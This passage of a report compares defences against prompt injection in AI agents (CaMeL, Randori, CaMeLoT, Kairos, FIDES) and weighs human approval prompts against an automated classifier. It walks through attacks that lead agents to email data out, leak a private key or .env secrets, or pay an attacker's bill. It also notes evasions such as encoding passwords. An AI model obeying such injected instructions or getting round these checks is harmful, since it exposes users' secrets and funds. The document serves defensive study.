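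Even with no policies, CaMeL completes fewer tasks because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks with several cooperating agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. CaMeL first needed an added description of each tool's output format, which an ordinary agent can work out from the output itself. Better models may therefore lose fewer tasks to planning without results, but they won't by themselves recover tasks that a policy forbids.

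### Repairs and remaining gaps

Several CaMeL agents can be insecure together even if each is secure alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected an orchestrator to one agent that queried a database and another that sent messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted in the database a request to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the orchestrator pasted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent's planner trusted the whole instruction and added the email to its plan.

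The proposed remedy passes instructions and data between agents in separate fields, and an interpreter rejects any instruction derived from a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent of the time with each agent protected separately. No attacks succeeded with the remedy. The same weakness could affect OpenClaw's delegation tool, where one model's request becomes another model's input, although the host still checks the resulting operation.

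Garby and colleagues found gaps inside a single CaMeL agent too. Suppose a program starts with a variable set to true and changes it to false only if a bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that line, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. An email that goes out only when the variable is true then reveals that the balance is high. An attacker would need the planning model to write such a program, so this is more an exception to CaMeL's guarantee than a likely attack.

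Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, runs in a language for which they have machine-checked proofs that labels follow data everywhere. It tests its program on simulated tools before using real ones. The planning model can also endorse a piece of untrusted data, which means declaring in advance that a certain step may rely on it. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. But endorsement gives a model some authority over the policy, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops an over-permissive planner from endorsing freely. The planner does, however, make these decisions before it reads anything an attacker wrote.

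Another extension, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), looks for policy violations before the program runs. It models every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. In the paper's example, an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident-response team approves. CaMeL would detect a missing approval when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start and returns the faulty path to the planning model, which can then add the approval. This saves time but does not loosen the policies, and CaMeLoT's simplified treatment of loops can cause it to reject some safe plans.

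### Kairos and the delayed decision

CaMeL needs an agent built around its interpreter, but Kairos, which Hempel and colleagues published in October 2026, works with an unmodified agent. Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks file changes and network requests as they leave it. The same check covers tool calls and scripts the agent writes, so the agent can't evade it by using the shell.

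For each of these effects, Kairos asks three questions:

1. Does one of the operator's rules forbid it? If so, Kairos refuses.
2. Do the values that steer it, such as a recipient, a web address or a command, come from a trusted source?
3. May the destination receive the data?

If the answers to the second and third questions are yes, Kairos releases the effect. Otherwise it defers the decision and, where possible, lets the agent continue. It applies a deferred file change to a copy that only the agent can see. It holds back a request that would change something elsewhere and gives the agent a placeholder reply. It decides immediately whether to allow a request to fetch a page, because the agent needs the actual contents.

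In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an agent follows an online guide to set up a code repository. One step is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Hooks are common, so blocking them all would break legitimate work. Kairos holds the change while the agent carries on. When the agent saves a version, the hook tries to send the user's private key to a stranger, and the policy blocks it. A decision-maker called an oracle then discards the hook. The oracle can be a person, but in the tests it was a language model without tools. It can release only what the policy has held, not what the policy has blocked.

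| Benchmark and agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | With Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | With Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

AgentDyn has open-ended tasks, in which the agent learns what to do as it goes. AutoDojo's attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence.

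Most of Kairos's security on AgentDojo came from the policy, while the oracle mainly allowed legitimate work that the policy alone would have blocked. When Hempel and colleagues had Kairos refuse everything the policy couldn't approve, the attack rate barely changed, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of the ordinary tasks. With the oracle on, the policy still released 83 per cent of effects in ordinary runs without an oracle call. The extra model calls increased the number of tokens, the units of text for which providers charge, by 17.7 per cent, or by 33.6 per cent under attack. CaMeL uses nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. The virtual machine added about two milliseconds to each file operation and one to each request, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond.

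Delays did more harm on open-ended work under attack, where the share of completed tasks fell from 55.5 per cent without a defence to 37.1 per cent with Kairos, partly because later steps depended on changes that Kairos was still holding.

Hempel and colleagues rank defences by multiplying the share of ordinary tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos scores 82.8, CaMeL 37.9 and the undefended agent 43.8. The undefended agent therefore ranks above CaMeL, even though it obeys nearly half of all attacks and CaMeL obeys almost none. That ranking may be reasonable if a successful attack does about as much harm as a failed task, but not if the attack can change a setting that affects every later session. If attacks were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach one half after about 25 attacks with Kairos and about 350 with CaMeL, though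 the CaMeL figure is based on a single successful attack.

The tests also didn't use the virtual machine. AgentDojo's tools exist only in memory, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos through an adapter that gave it each tool's name and arguments. In real use, Kairos receives only files and requests and has to infer more. The researchers ran each configuration once.

Kairos recognises a trusted or secret value by matching text, so it is meant for an agent that follows an attacker's instructions without disguising the data. An agent that encoded a password before sending it could get past the check for secrets, although the request would still have to go through Kairos. Kairos also ignores changes that stay inside the virtual machine. A poisoned page can therefore still alter any memory or settings the agent keeps there, and Kairos can act only when the altered agent tries to affect something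 outside.

### FIDES and its two labels

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, attaches two labels to everything an agent reads. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is public, private or user identity. User identity covers credentials and personal data. When FIDES combines material, it keeps the more restrictive label of each kind, so a trusted private file and an untrusted public web page together become untrusted and private.

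Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report containing an instruction to read `.env`, a file of secrets, and post its contents as a public comment:

1. The agent reads the report, which FIDES labels untrusted and public.
2. The model obeys and opens `.env`. FIDES allows this but labels the contents private.
3. The model tries to post the comment. The developer has marked that tool as accepting only public material, so FIDES blocks the call or asks a person.

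If the report had contained an instruction to overwrite a file, FIDES would have blocked that too, because the developer has set the file-writing tool not to run once the agent has read anything untrusted. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model, which works from summaries written by a second model that has no tools.

Microsoft includes FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental, Python-only feature that developers have to turn on. Microsoft warns in the documentation that one untrusted report can make the rest of a run untrusted, which is safe but may block a lot of later work. Garby and colleagues criticise the underlying design because it deliberately doesn't track secrets that affect which steps a program takes, so an auditor can't always tell a harmless release from a leak.

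### Missing rules, blocked work and permitted harm

A control can fail because nobody wrote the rule that would have stopped an attack. Suppose the developer of the GitHub agent forgets to label the tool that reads files. By default, FIDES treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as failing closed, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality, because the contents of `.env` would also count as public. In Microsoft's example, the comment tool accepts public material even after the agent has read something untrusted, so under the documented rules the agent could post the secrets in a comment.

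A complete policy may instead block work the owner wants. Some of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on it, such as by paying a bill. Files are untrusted, but the payment tool requires trusted details. In Garby and colleagues' tests, Randori couldn't do such tasks without endorsement. When they removed endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

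An action the operator permits, such as a payment, can still do harm. Both successful attacks on Randori replaced the bill with a demand to pay the attacker. The owner had asked the agent to pay whatever was in the file, and it did. No rule about sources can distinguish the original bill from the attacker's, since both arrive in the same file. DeepMind had one such case in its own tests of CaMeL and considered it outside the attacks CaMeL was meant to stop. The attacks that got past Kairos on AutoDojo also targeted tasks that required the agent to follow instructions in a document.

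An operator can add a missing label once someone notices the gap. But he will still have to choose between blocking the bill and risking paying a false one, however carefully he writes the policy, unless something else can verify the payee. A list of known suppliers would help, as long as the agent can't edit it. If the supplier is new, a person probably has to decide whether to pay.

### How often approvers miss a dangerous request

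CaMeL and FIDES can both ask the user whether to allow a blocked action. In Garby and colleagues' banking test with GPT-5.2, CaMeL's policies accounted for 14 lost runs out of 48, so CaMeL might have had to question the user in nearly a third of the runs. In those cases, its protection would have depended on how carefully the user answered. According to Willison, DeepMind itself warned of user fatigue, in which people who face constant requests start approving everything.

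Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an announcement from August 2026, says users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful person would approve just as many if the rest were the only unsafe requests. A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative, and Hyrax, a company blog, reports one by Anthropic. In that test, 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) caught the dangerous command. Auto Mode's classifier, the model that judges requests in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers' catch rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

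Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since people missed most dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. Many may not have understood what the commands would do, or may have assumed a well-known product wouldn't propose anything destructive.

Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic benchmark in which the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and missed 17 per cent of real cases of an agent going too far. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would stop eight or nine of them and also block about 40 harmless requests, while a person would stop one or two of the dangerous ones.

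Having a person check the commands the classifier allows would add little protection. If their errors were independent, the share of dangerous commands that got through would fall only from 11 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

### Whether to keep a person in the loop

Anthropic concludes from its tests that Auto Mode matches or outperforms manual review on every measure it tried, and reports that business customers who use the setting submit about 25 per cent more code changes. The 25 per cent figure is weak evidence, because Anthropic benefits when its agents run longer and the customers who turned Auto Mode on may have been more productive anyway. The test with dangerous commands is much stronger evidence, but it covers only mistakes and attacks that the testers chose. Rehberger designed an attack for Auto Mode, and it mostly succeeded.

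One reason to keep a human reviewer is that the user may have information the classifier lacks, such as that a server is live or that he owes a supplier nothing. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intention is unclear or when it has too little information about the environment. In a passage that Resilient Cyber quotes, Anthropic also warned that Auto Mode can't simply replace careful human review where critical systems are at stake. Most testers, however, did not review carefully.

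People may do better when they review less often and see something they can judge. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes and 3 per cent of individual prompts. They clearly read the plans, but they may reject one because they want different code rather than because they have spotted a danger. No comparable test shows how many dangerous plans they would catch.

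An owner asked to approve a settings change in one of OpenClaw's restricted runs would probably judge it better than the testers judged dangerous commands, because requests to change settings are rarer and easier to understand. But approval shouldn't be the only defense against an attack.

The evidence favours an automated check over a person for the hundreds of routine commands in a coding session. For the few actions that could do lasting damage, an operator can use a fixed rule to stop the agent, then ask someone who knows the facts and has time to look. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox as a safe alternative to permission prompts, but says it takes a lot of maintenance because the user has to configure each new capability.

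### Whether anyone uses these designs

In a 2026 SC Media article, a writer at the security company Sophos claimed that no mainstream agent product had adopted designs such as CaMeL, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI. The claim fits what two of the developers say about their products. Anthropic describes prompts, a classifier and an optional sandbox for Claude Code, and Nous Research mostly relies on isolating Hermes. Neither describes a planning model that never reads untrusted text. It is harder to confirm that the other three products lack one, because companies don't usually list the defences they don't use.

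FIDES is a partial exception because it combines data labels with a separate model for untrusted text, as CaMeL does, and a large company distributes it. But it is an experimental option in a toolkit, not a finished agent that uses the design by default, so the claim about the five products can still be true.

Adoption has been slow for practical reasons. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a study that compares defences, left CaMeL out of one benchmark because its interpreter and policies would have had to be rebuilt for that benchmark. Hempel and colleagues left it out of AgentDyn because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins. Personal assistants do a lot of open-ended work that is hard to plan this way. For example, a request to read the owner's email and deal with whatever is urgent doesn't give a planning model enough information to write the program.
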